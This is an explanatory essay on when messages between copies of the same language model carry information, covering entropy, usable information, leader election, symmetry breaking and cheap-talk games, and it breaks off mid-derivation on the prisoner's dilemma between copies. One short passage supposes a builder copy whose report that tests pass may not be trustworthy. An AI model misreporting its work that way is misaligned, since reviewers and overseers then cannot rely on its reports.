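# When messages between copies of the same AI model carry information

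## What two copies of a model share, and what a message can convey

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The weights are stored in a file, so a company can run as many copies of the model as it has computers for. Developers also make copies work together by splitting a job among them and letting them write to one another in ordinary English.

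In the simplest case, two copies of one model, A and B, get the same prompt, which contains the source code of a booking program and a complaint that some customers' confirmations show the wrong day. A is about to tell B that the program applies its time-zone correction twice, once when it stores a booking and once when it prints the confirmation. But B has the same weights and has read the same prompt, so it also has whatever led A to that conclusion. The message seems to add nothing, because B could in principle work it out before it arrives.

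Copies in real use are rarely that similar. One may have opened a file that the other has not, random sampling may have led them to write different text, or one may have been told to build and the other to review. How useful is a message between copies as these differences grow, and is it useful at all when there are none?

Software with this structure already exists. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, which users have to switch on, in which one session, the lead, starts several teammates. Each teammate is a separate instance with its own context and runs on the lead's model by default. Teammates write to each other through mailbox files. Claude Code also has simpler helpers called subagents. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, their conversations start fresh unless the subagent is a fork of an existing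 conversation. A fork and the conversation it was copied from are close to the pair A and B.

### Weights, context and chance

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. Its context is everything it has read and written so far, including its instructions. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the space for this text to a "working memory", separate from the data the model was trained on. Text that two copies have in common is their shared context, and text that only one of them has is its private context.

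A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at 2 it becomes 67 to 33. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the most likely token. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws.

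In theory, two copies with the same weights, context, temperature and seed write identical text. In practice, their outputs are similar but don't always match exactly. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a model wrote five short news items about a journey to Mars. With no seed and a temperature of 0.7, one item described SpaceX launching a crew and another described a NASA spacecraft entering orbit. With a fixed seed and a temperature of 0, all five reported the landing of the same rover, but only two matched word for word. That model is long out of date, but OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

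Small differences in the input matter too. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that a single extra space in the prompt can change the output. Telling one copy that it is "agent 1" and the other that it is "agent 2" changes the input much more.

### When two copies count as the same

*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* (Hebbar, 2024) distinguishes several things people can mean when they call two AIs "the same". Two outputs may come from identical weights, or only from the same pretraining run, the long first stage of training, after which developers can fine-tune the model into different variants. They may come from the same context. The processes that produce them may share a store of notes. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using a score called the reward, the outputs may receive the same reward. They may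 also come from contexts with the same role in training, meaning that the model learned to behave in both under the same kind of incentive.

A system can easily have some of these without the others. In a debate protocol, two debaters argue before a judge, and developers may run all three from one set of weights. The debaters' positions mirror each other, but the judge had a different kind of incentive in training. Hebbar also imagines Claude and GPT taking turns in one conversation and being trained as a single player, so that they share the context and the reward but have different weights. In the reverse case, a single model plays red, blue and green in one game with a separate reward for each colour, so the three players share weights and context but not incentives.

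A's message is redundant only if A and B have exactly the same weights and B's context contains everything in A's. Weights store what a model learned in training, so two different models can be given the same prompt and each still have information the other lacks. Even two fine-tuned variants of one base model may differ in this way. For B to predict A's exact words, and not just A's evidence, their random draws must also match.

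Two copies of a model with the same weights and the same context have the same goals, because a model's goals at any moment come from its weights and context. The copies don't also need a common reward or a common role in training. But their interests can still conflict when their goals involve words like "yourself", which refer to a different copy in each case. If two copies are told to split a sum of money and "get as much as possible for yourself", their contexts are identical but each wants the larger share.

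Whether a message is redundant depends on what the receiver has, regardless of which of these senses counts as identity. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent places to draw the boundary around an AI, including the instance, the model and the persona.

### Measuring what a message tells

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures uncertainty in bits. If X is something with several possible outcomes x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

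H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Now let A toss a fair coin where B cannot see it, while a faulty display shows B the result and gets it wrong one time in ten. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known. With X the coin and Y the display, it is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

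I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The display therefore tells B 0.53 bits about the coin.

Suppose A then sends B a truthful message about how the coin fell. If B had seen nothing, the message would be worth the full bit. After the display, it is worth the 0.47 bits that were still open. If B had watched the coin land, it would be worth nothing. The wording is the same each time, and only B's starting point changes. Conditional mutual information captures this. With M for the message and C for the receiver's context,

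I(X;M|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|C,M).

A message is redundant about X when this quantity is zero. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a short proof that if no copy has evidence about X beyond the shared context, any message a copy could send is redundant about X. The paper also distinguishes a system's design from what happens in a particular run, since a design can let one copy read another's output and the message may still carry no evidence that the reader lacked.

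Private facts that are uninformative individually can answer a question when combined. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example equivalent to tossing three fair coins and asking whether the number of heads is odd. Someone has to see all three coins to learn anything about the answer, because odd and even are still equally likely after seeing one or two. So a test of whether copies have anything useful to tell each other has to consider their private contexts together.

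### Facts, choices and work

A message between copies can convey a fact about the world, such as the contents of a log file. It can also convey a choice, such as what the sender has picked or what it will do next. Or it can save the receiver work by giving a conclusion that already follows from the receiver's own context but takes effort to reach.

Economists have long studied messages about facts and choices as "cheap talk", which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Sending such a message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, the sender remains free to act otherwise, and the listener cannot check the message. It can still convey information. In their simplest example, a job applicant knows whether she has high or low ability. Because she would be unhappy in a job that does not suit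 her ability, she can simply tell the employer which she has, and the employer has every reason to believe her.

Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, likewise treats private information and intentions as separate topics. The difference matters because talking about an intention, unlike talking about a fact, may change it. Farrell and Rabin point out that once a speaker has announced a plan and expects the listener to respond to it, her reasons for carrying it out may have changed.

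Not everything one copy writes to another is cheap talk in this strict sense. Any copy that can run the tests can easily check the message "The third test fails", but it can't easily check "I will leave the tests to you".

When one copy of a model tells another what it chose, the amount of information in the message depends on the random draw behind the choice. Suppose A, with the whole booking program in its context, repairs the storage code 80% of the time and the printing code 20% of the time. B has the same weights and context, so it could in principle work out these odds, though whether real models can do this is a separate question. B cannot work out the outcome of A's draw unless the two copies also share their random draws, so learning the outcome gives B 0.72 bits of information without shared draws and zero with them. This information is about A and tells B nothing more about the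 bug.

A message can save its recipient computational work, which Shannon's measure doesn't count. Suppose that B has the product of two large prime numbers and A sends it the two primes. The primes follow from the product, so the message carries zero bits, yet it may spare B a computation that it could never have finished. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute this problem to the classical theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, deterministic processing cannot add information. Their counterexample is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and no human data. It would be odd to say that it had learned almost nothing.

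Finzi and colleagues address this by defining information relative to an observer with limited computation, so the same data can be random to one observer and structured to another. They are concerned with training data, but extending the idea to messages between copies seems fair, since a copy of a language model is also an observer with limited computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise notes that his own proof applies only to a perfect reader of the evidence. A real model can improve by using more computation on a context it already has, and exchanging messages is one way to do that.

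### The same bug with different files and different roles

In the booking program example, as long as A and B both have all the code, A's message about the double correction contains no fact that B lacks. But it can save B work, since A may have traced a date through dozens of functions to find the double correction. It may also save B from a mistake if B's random draws differed from A's and led it to follow a wrong line of reasoning.

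If A instead has only the storage code and B only the printing code, each file looks correct by itself, because a program has to apply the correction somewhere. The message "My file already applies the correction" now gives B a new fact that, together with B's own file, exposes the bug. But if each copy learns of the other's correction and deletes its own, the program ends up with no correction and some customers still see the wrong day. One copy has to say "I will remove mine, leave yours", and the other has to go along with it. Anthropic advises users of agent teams to give each teammate its own set of files, because the tool does not keep their working copies apart. This prevents another kind of accident, but it does not settle which copy should remove its correction.

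What counts as work also depends on which files B can open. If B cannot open a file with three thousand lines of storage code, a summary of that code is pure fact to B. If B can open the file, it could have read the code and written the summary itself, so the summary's value is the reading it saves.

Copies can also differ in their roles. If both again have all the code, but A is told to write the repair and B to review it, they have the same facts about the program, but each has instructions the other doesn't know. A may have been told not to touch the database, for instance. B can no longer predict A's next step by asking what it would do itself. It has to know A's instructions and ask what it would do under them.

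The two copies also do different work, since a reviewer looks for faults that a builder could have found but did not look for. Even the files they share may affect the two copies differently inside. According to Hebbar's account of how these models compute, two contexts share internal states only up to the point where their texts first differ, so a role instruction at the very start changes how a copy processes everything after it.

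All this assumes that the builder and the reviewer have the same goal. If A's instructions are to get the repair out today and B's are to stop any change that might lose a booking, B has reason to doubt A's report that the tests pass, and may do better to run them itself.

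## Why a message between exact copies adds no information

Suppose A and B again have the same weights and the same prompt, which contains the whole booking program and the complaint. Suppose also that both run at temperature 0, so they always choose the most likely token. That token depends only on the weights w and the context c, so A's message is a function of the two, m = f(w, c).

Its conditional entropy is therefore zero. For any particular w and c, one message has probability 1 and every other message has probability 0. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the formula for entropy gives 0 bits, and averaging over different weights and contexts leaves it at 0. A message can't reduce the uncertainty about anything else by more than its own uncertainty, so for any question X,

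I(X;M|W,C) ≤ H(M|W,C) = 0.

X could be the location of the bug or next week's weather. A's message is redundant about both.

This holds even if B can't inspect its weights. B runs on the same weights as A, so it writes the same message if it continues from the same context. Since the weights are the same throughout, the formulas below leave out W.

### What random draws add

Above temperature 0, the message also depends on the random numbers r that the software uses to pick the tokens, so m = f(c, r). B therefore can't predict A's message with certainty. If each token adds half a bit of entropy on average, a 200-token message has 100 bits of entropy.

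All 100 bits are about r. Once c and r are fixed, the message is fixed too, so I(R;M|C) = H(M|C). And the random numbers have nothing to do with the bug, which means that

I(X;M|C) ≤ I(X;R|C) = 0.

One can treat the small mismatches between real runs at temperature 0 the same way, as a little extra randomness.

If the model usually finds bugs of this kind, A's answer that the storage code is at fault is evidence for someone who has not seen the prompt. But B has seen it, and could in principle work out that the model answers "storage" 80% of the time here. A's answer is a random sample from that distribution, so it gives B no further evidence about where the bug is.

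A real copy may be unable to work out those odds, in which case A's answer gives it some information about them, and ten answers give it more. This is why a majority vote over samples (drawing several answers independently and taking the most frequent) can be more accurate than a single answer. If there are two possible answers and each draw is right 60% of the time, the majority of five draws is right 68% of the time. A copy that could compute the odds would pick the likelier answer without the draws.

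### Many copies and many rounds

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proposition covers any number of copies exchanging messages for as long as they like. Let C be the context they share, E₁ to E_K the private evidence of each of K copies, and D everything they write to one another. Each message may depend on the sender's private evidence, the shared context, earlier messages and fresh random draws. The proposition is that

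if I(X;E₁,…,E_K|C) = 0, then I(X;D|C) = 0.

An ideal reader who sees the context and the whole discussion therefore answers no more accurately than one who sees only the context.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem according to which processing data cannot increase what the data tell about something else. The first message depends on one copy's evidence, on C and on random draws. The second depends on the same kinds of thing and on the first message, and so on, so D as a whole is a function of the evidence, the context and the draws. Writing E for all the private evidence together, one can split up the information in E and D in two ways:

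I(X;E,D|C) = I(X;E|C) + I(X;D|E,C)

I(X;E,D|C) = I(X;D|C) + I(X;E|D,C).

The term I(X;D|E,C) is zero because, once the evidence and context are known, D varies only with the random draws. The term I(X;E|D,C) can't be negative. So I(X;D|C) is at most I(X;E|C), which is zero by assumption. This assumption always holds for exact copies because they have no private evidence.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi restricts the result to a closed world, where no copy gets feedback from outside. If A runs the booking program and reads the confirmation it prints, A has evidence that was not in the prompt, and A's report gives B a new fact. Coding agents routinely run programs, so two sessions that start as exact copies may soon differ.

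As with the three coins earlier, the condition has to cover all the private evidence jointly. In the booking program, imagine three files that may each reverse the sign of the time difference. The confirmation shows the right day only if an even number of them do. Three copies hold one file each. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ equal 1 for a file that reverses the sign and 0 otherwise, with both values equally likely and the files independent. The question is then

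X = E₁ ⊕ E₂ ⊕ E₃,

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when the number of ones is odd. All three bits together give the full answer, so I(X;E₁,E₂,E₃) = 1 bit. But I(X;E_j|E_i) = 0 for every pair: someone who knows one bit learns nothing about X from a second.

For the copy that holds the third file, a message about the first file adds zero bits, and a message about the second then adds one bit. If they arrive in the opposite order, the values swap. A developer who tried to save tokens by deleting every message that is uninformative by itself would delete both.

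However, useful private evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer. The copies still have to mention it, pass it on, combine it and interpret it correctly, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out.

The data processing inequality also lets us compare one agent that reads everything with a system whose agents work from one another's summaries. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) write the messages as M = g(C), where C is the full context and g may be random. A reader of C can produce M from C and then apply any method for answering from M, with the same error rate. So the lowest error rate achievable from the full context is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages.

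Their comparison is with an agent that sees only the messages. B also has the full context, so in principle it does just as well without A's message.

### How short a message can be

In real use, the receiving copy often already has part of the sender's information. In 1973 David Slepian and Jack Wolf worked out the fewest bits the sender needs in that case. Suppose A observes a long sequence of values U, while B observes a related sequence Z. A can send U to B with about H(U|Z) bits per value and no fewer, with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Surprisingly, A doesn't have to see Z, only to know how the two sequences are related.

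In the earlier example, a faulty display shows B the wrong side of the coin one time in ten. A can report 1,000 tosses to B in roughly 470 bits without knowing which of B's readings were wrong.

A smaller example shows how this is possible. The booking program has three on/off settings. A has today's settings and B has yesterday's, and both know that at most one has changed. The four possibilities, no change or a change to any one of the three settings, are equally likely, so B's uncertainty about today's settings is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A doesn't know yesterday's settings. Sending all three of today's would take 3 bits, but A can instead tell B whether today's first and second settings are the same and whether today's second and third are the same, which takes 2 bits.

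Suppose today's settings are on, on, off. A's answers are "same" and "different", which leaves B with two candidates that differ in every position, on-on-off and off-off-on. If yesterday's settings were on, off, off, the first candidate is one change away and the second is two, so B knows the first is right.

For exact copies H(U|Z) is zero, and the shortest sufficient message is no message.

IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a related result by Luis Lastras and colleagues for receivers that can draw logical conclusions. The sender can leave out whatever the receiver will deduce, and can also drop details that don't matter for the deductions. Here too, the limit on how far the message can be compressed is essentially the same whether or not the sender knows what the receiver already knows, although that knowledge normally saves bits in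 this kind of lossy compression.

### Surprisal under the receiver's context

A language model can score a message from another source with the same probabilities it uses to write. The surprisal of a message m in context c is log₂ 1/p(m|c), which is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. When the probabilities are correct, the average surprisal equals the entropy. The surprisal of A's message in B's context is therefore a natural measure of how redundant the message is to B.

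Surprisal needs careful interpretation, because random draws raise it just as facts do. If A is an exact copy of B and the odds are again 80% for the storage code and 20% for the printing code, "storage" has a surprisal of 0.32 bits for B and "printing" has 2.32 bits. The average is 0.722 bits.

Now suppose A has also read an error log. One log in six points to the printing code, and A then says "printing" 95% of the time. The other five point to the storage code, and A then says "storage" 95% of the time. Over all logs, A still says "printing" 20% of the time, so the average surprisal for B is again 0.722 bits. For someone who knew the log, the average surprisal would be only 0.286 bits. The difference, 0.436 bits, is how much information A's message gives B about the log.

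| What A has read | B's average surprisal | Due to A's random draws | Due to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared prompt only | 0.722 bits | 0.722 bits | 0 |
| The shared prompt and the log | 0.722 bits | 0.286 bits | 0.436 bits |

Separating the two parts requires scoring the message twice, once under B's context and once under A's, and taking the difference. The average difference is an upper limit on how much B learns from the message about A's private context, and therefore about the bug. It can exceed the actual amount because B's odds for the message may be worse than the best possible without the log.

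Correcting a receiver takes more bits when it is confident in its mistake. If B gives the true location of the bug a probability of one in a thousand, a message that names it has a surprisal of about 10 bits, compared with 2 bits if B were undecided between four locations. In the theory that IBM Research describes, the number of bits needed to correct a receiver, relative to informing an ignorant one, grows without limit as the receiver's false belief becomes more specific and more strongly held. If A is an exact copy of B with the same false belief, it will not send the correction.

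Reasoning also complicates scoring. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before a message. If B scores A's message directly after the prompt, without reasoning first, the surprisal may be high even though A and B are exact copies at temperature 0. The message still contains no new information in Shannon's sense, because B would write the same message after doing the same reasoning.

### Readers with limited computation

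The argument so far assumes that B can extract everything its context implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with an army that intercepts encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an army that can't decrypt them can't use that information.

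Their remedy is to fix a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method f takes what the reader has seen and returns probabilities for X. The 𝒱-entropy is the lowest average surprisal that any method in the set achieves:

H_𝒱(X|C) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f[C](X)].

Applied to a message, the usable information is the fall in this quantity when the reader gets M as well as C:

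H_𝒱(X|C) − H_𝒱(X|C,M).

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, the measure is the same as Shannon's, and a message from an exact copy scores zero. If 𝒱 contains only the methods B can carry out before it has to answer, the score can be positive. It can't be negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore what it receives.

The data processing inequality fails for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a common encryption scheme. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same Shannon information about any question, but decryption raises the usable information from about zero to the plain text's level. A's reasoning can also raise the usable information for the booking program. The proposition about exact copies remains true of Shannon information, but it doesn't apply to the information that readers like B can use.

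*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version of the measure for single inputs, which can be negative when the model would have done better to ignore the input. Suppose B gives each of four functions a probability of 25%. If A's explanation raises B's probability for the right function to 90%, B gains log₂(0.9/0.25) = 1.85 bits from the message. If the explanation leads B to favor a wrong function and lowers the right one to 5%, the result is −2.32 bits. An ideal reader would have gained zero bits from either message.

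Limited computation also changes the count of random bits. Suppose the generator behind A's random draws starts from a 128-bit seed and A writes 1,000 tokens with half a bit of surprisal each. The surprisals add up to 500 bits, but the context and the seed determine the entire text, so its Shannon entropy given the context is at most 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure generator has nearly the maximum entropy for any observer whose running time is at most polynomial in the seed length. This requires a long enough seed and an output length that is also at most polynomial in the seed length. The same should hold for text that A picks using such numbers. B shares A's weights and prompt, but without the seed it has no practical way to predict the draws.

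Finzi and colleagues also distinguish this apparent randomness from the structure that a limited observer can learn. They measure that structure by the length of the best program that runs within the time limit. Output from a secure generator contains almost none of it. So when a long message is unpredictable only because of its random draws, there can be almost nothing in it that B can use, even though it contains many bits.

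### Work that a message saves

The physicist Charles Bennett described the opposite case in 1988. In a passage quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), he says a message's value lies in its "buried redundancy", the parts that the receiver could have worked out, but only with considerable effort. The value is "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator" that the receiver doesn't have to repeat.

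Bennett formalizes this as logical depth. An object is deep if every program that produces it quickly is much longer than the shortest program that produces it, so every plausible explanation of the object involves a long computation. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) also defines relative depth, where y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. This definition fits messages between exact copies well, because A's diagnosis may be deep relative to the prompt even though its conditional entropy given the prompt is zero. The prompt is what Bennett calls "ambitious", meaning that it sets off a long computation without containing evidence that anyone has done it.

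He also shows that a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones. By the same reasoning, a message that A writes without any thought should save B very little computation. Nobody can prove in general that an object is shallow, so we can't use depth to certify that a message saved no computation. Usable information is more practical because we can estimate it from examples. Xu and colleagues show that if the set of methods is not too complex, the error of the estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

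Suppose A writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then sends B a 50-token diagnosis. To predict the diagnosis, B would have to redo the reasoning unless it found a shortcut, and since B has the same weights as A, it is no more likely than A to find one. Reading the 50 tokens takes much less compute.

How much work B saves depends on how much easier the result is to check than to find. To check the double correction, B can go straight to the two lines A names. If A's message is "The rest of the program is fine", B has to either trust A or read the rest of the program. Trusting A is risky because a copy with the same weights is likely to overlook the same things.

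If exact copies run side by side at temperature 0, B writes the same reasoning as A at the same time. A's diagnosis arrives just as B reaches the same one, so the message saves B no work. It can save work only if B waits for it or does something else in the meantime. To work on the program at once without duplicating each other, the copies need some difference, such as a label or different random draws, that sends them to different parts of it.

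Messages also take computation to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares a discussion with independent answers that use the same number of tokens. Let K copies talk for T rounds, with each copy rereading the prompt and the other copies' latest messages from the second round on. If r is the share of an answer's tokens in the prompt and answer together, the discussion costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

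independent answers. With five copies, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, so that r = 0.5, that comes to 20 answers. The five copies write only ten messages between them, and reading takes up the other half of the budget. Whether the discussion or a vote among 20 answers does better is an empirical question, which the proposition about redundant evidence leaves open.

Messages can also help a copy that doesn't make good use of its own context. Models sometimes overlook relevant text in a long prompt or get distracted by irrelevant text. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing the full context C with a degraded version C̃, in which noise hides or alters some of the text. The data processing inequality guarantees that C has at least as much information about the answer as any message made from C, but it doesn't guarantee this for C̃. If B has lost track of the storage code that was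 in its prompt of several hundred pages from the beginning, A can remind B of it.

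## Messages about what the sender will do

By now A and B both know that the booking program corrects the time zone twice. Someone still has to repair the code, and someone has to write to the customers whose confirmations showed the wrong day. Each copy has time for only one job, so if both pick the same one, the other job doesn't get done. Both copies know the same facts about the program, but each still needs to know which job the other will do.

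At temperature 0, talking can't settle which copy does which task. A writes, "I'll do the repair, you write the letters." B has the same weights and context, so it writes the same thing at the same moment. Each copy sees the clash and gives way by writing, "Fine, you do the repair, I'll write the letters," so now both have the letters. Two people who meet in a corridor and step to the same side have this problem too, but they soon escape it because, unlike exact copies, they never move in perfect unison.

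### Why more messages don't help

The computer scientist Dana Angluin published the general result in 1980. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, gives a short proof by induction. In the proof, several processes run the same deterministic program, start in the same state and occupy symmetric positions in a network, meaning that the network looks the same from each of them. In each round, every process sends its messages, receives the others' messages and then computes.

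By induction, all the processes are in the same state s_k after any number of rounds k. For k = 0 this holds by assumption. If it holds after round k, then all of them send the same messages in the next round, because what a process sends depends only on its state. Their positions are symmetric, so they also receive the same messages. They do the same computation on them and end up in the same state s_(k+1). So if one process ever decides "I am the leader", every other process decides the same thing in the same round. This is true however many messages they exchange and however the messages are designed.

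Itai and Rodeh describe Angluin's own argument in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. It uses a ring of four processors in which opposite processors are always in the same state, so any program either picks two leaders or never finishes. The proof in *Leader Election* also covers networks where every process has a link to every other, as in a team of agents that each have a mailbox.

Real copies rarely run in step. If A's message arrives before B has written its own, their contexts differ from then on. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* extends the impossibility result to networks where messages can take any amount of time. Uneven timing may well break the symmetry between the processes, but some possible orders of events preserve it, so no deterministic program can guarantee a leader. In practice, a chance difference in timing will often be enough to choose one.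 If the software adds all messages to one shared log, both copies can see whose message came first.

The theorem applies only to tasks in which the copies have to make different choices. If A and B were exact copies running at temperature 0 and had to choose the same date format, they would succeed every time without exchanging messages.

### Names and rules

Different names remove the obstacle. In the simplest rule, which Itai and Rodeh mention, the processor with the highest number leads. If A knows it is agent 1, B knows it is agent 2 and both know that agent 1 does the repair, they don't need a message. If each knows only its own number, one exchange of numbers is enough.

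The copies can manage with even less communication. *Leader Election* describes a method for processes that share a clock. Process number v waits until phase v and declares itself leader if it has received no message by then, because the silence means that no process has a lower number. With two copies, only the one with the lower number ever sends a message.

However, giving two copies different names may achieve nothing if they have no rule for using the names. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had pairs of copies collect eight coloured balls in at most ten steps, without messages. A pair obtained a ball only if exactly one of the two chose it. At temperature 0, no pair finished, even when the prompt called one copy the Leader and the other the Follower. Both chose the most conspicuous ball, clashed, revised their choice in the same way and clashed again. The names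 made the two contexts different, so Angluin's theorem no longer ruled out coordination, but the difference did not affect which ball each copy chose. A message could have helped, because the Leader could have proposed how to divide the balls and the Follower could have accepted.

### Random announcements

Without names, the copies can use private randomness. Let each copy choose the repair with probability p, independently of the other. They end up with different jobs with probability

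2p(1 − p),

which is at most 1/2, at p = 1/2. A model with a strong habit does worse. If it picks the repair 80% of the time, two copies split the jobs only 32% of the time. If the copies also share a seed, they make the same draws and never split them.

Now let them talk before they choose. In each round, both copies announce a job at random, with equal odds. If the announcements differ, each copy does the job it announced. If they match, both ignore them and announce again. If the announcements still match after T rounds, each copy makes a final random choice without talking. They fail only if all T pairs of announcements match and the final choices match too, so the probability of success is

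1 − (1/2)^(T+1) = 1 − 2^−(T+1).

One round of announcements raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, three rounds raise it to 94%, and nine raise it to 99.9%. For the copies with the 80% habit, three rounds raise it to only 79%.

Each announcement conveys a single bit about the sender's random draw and nothing about the bug or the customers. Such bits were worthless when exact copies had a question to answer, but they help when the copies have jobs to divide. The copies lack a shared way to tell themselves apart, and they gain one once their announcements differ, because both then know which copy said "repair" and which said "letters".

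More copies make blind choice much worse. Yuan and colleagues prove that if N copies choose among K options independently and with the same odds, the probability that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For two copies and two jobs this gives the 1/2 above, and for five copies and five jobs it gives less than 4%. The limit depends only on the number of copies and the number of jobs, so no prompt or temperature that leaves the copies with identical odds can exceed it. In the game with the balls, two copies need at least four steps to collect all eight, choosing from eight balls, then six, four and two. The probability that they never clash is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

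With messages, a large group can first choose a leader at random and let the leader assign the jobs. In Itai and Rodeh's method, each of the *a* remaining candidates stands for election with probability 1/*a*, and everyone counts how many stood. If exactly one did, it becomes the leader. If several did, only they continue, and if nobody did, the same candidates repeat the round. Two processors need two rounds on average, and a very large group needs only about 2.44.

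The method requires every process to know the size of the group. *Leader Election* explains that in a ring of unknown size, even randomness can't guarantee a correct result. In a ring of six, each process may happen to draw the same random bits as the process three places away, and then none of them can tell whether it is in a ring of six or a ring of three.

Randomness also makes it harder for copies to coordinate when they need to do the same thing. Yuan and colleagues show that the probability of two copies independently picking the same option is at most the overlap of their odds, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each option. If A picks the repair 80% of the time and B picks it 20% of the time, the overlap is 40%. They split the two jobs 68% of the time but choose the same job only 32% of the time. The copies therefore need to recognize first whether a task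 calls for the same action or different ones.

### When both copies want the same job

In the plan with random announcements, neither copy has a reason to switch jobs after announcing one. If A has said "repair" and B has said "letters", each does best by doing the job it announced, given that the other will too. Game theorists call such a combination of choices an equilibrium. There are two equilibria here, one for each way of dividing the jobs, and the copies use their messages to settle on one.

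Joseph Farrell analysed this use of cheap talk in 1987 with a model of two firms, each deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Each firm would prefer to be the one that enters, but would rather stay out than have both enter. He found that announcing their intentions beforehand makes it less likely that both will enter, but doesn't rule it out.

Copies of one model can be in the same position if their instructions tell each to do well for itself. Suppose the copy that does the repair gets 2 points, the copy that writes the letters gets 1, and both get 0 if they choose the same job. If they can't exchange messages, each copy chooses the repair with probability 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium. Either job then earns a copy 2/3 of a point on average, so it has no reason to change. The two copies choose different jobs 4/9 of the time.

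With one round of announcements, a copy can insist on "repair" a little more often, because a clash in the announcements hurts it less than a clash in the work. At equilibrium, each copy now announces "repair" 80% of the time. With two rounds, each copy announces "repair" in the first round 94% of the time.

| Rounds of announcements | Success, no preference | Success, both prefer the repair |
|---|---|---|
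| 0 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 | 75% | 62% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 66.4% |
| Many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 66.7% |

Extra rounds of talk soon stop helping the rivals. With many rounds ahead, both almost always announce that they will do the repair, so the announcements carry hardly any information. Each copy's average score approaches 1 point, which is what it would have got by writing the letters from the start. A rule such as "agent 1 does the repair" would give the pair a total of 3 points every time, and neither copy would gain by breaking it.

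Talk can also fail when the players are not rivals. Every game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative and the listener acts on what it already believed (Wolitzky 2024, *Cheap Talk*). Copies of the same model are unlikely to misunderstand each other's English, though.

### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the standard argument for defecting. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. It is better either way, so two players who follow this argument get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

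The argument becomes controversial when the other player is a copy. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) connects it to Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take or leave a thousand dollars in a transparent box. The person also gets an opaque box, which contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected them to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. The choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, yet people who leave the thousand usually end up richer.

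Lewis points out that the best way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's choice serves as the prediction. Lewis's list of possible replicas includes "a pattern of bits in a computer", which fits a second copy of a language model fairly well.

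A causal reasoner asks what its choice will bring about. Since its choice doesn't affect the other copy's, it defects. Lewis takes this side himself, and he would defect however alike the players are and however sure they are of deciding alike. An evidential reasoner asks how well things are likely to go given that it makes a certain choice. Its answer depends on the match probability q, the probability that the other copy acts as it does. On average, cooperating earns it

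3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q,

and defecting earns it

1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

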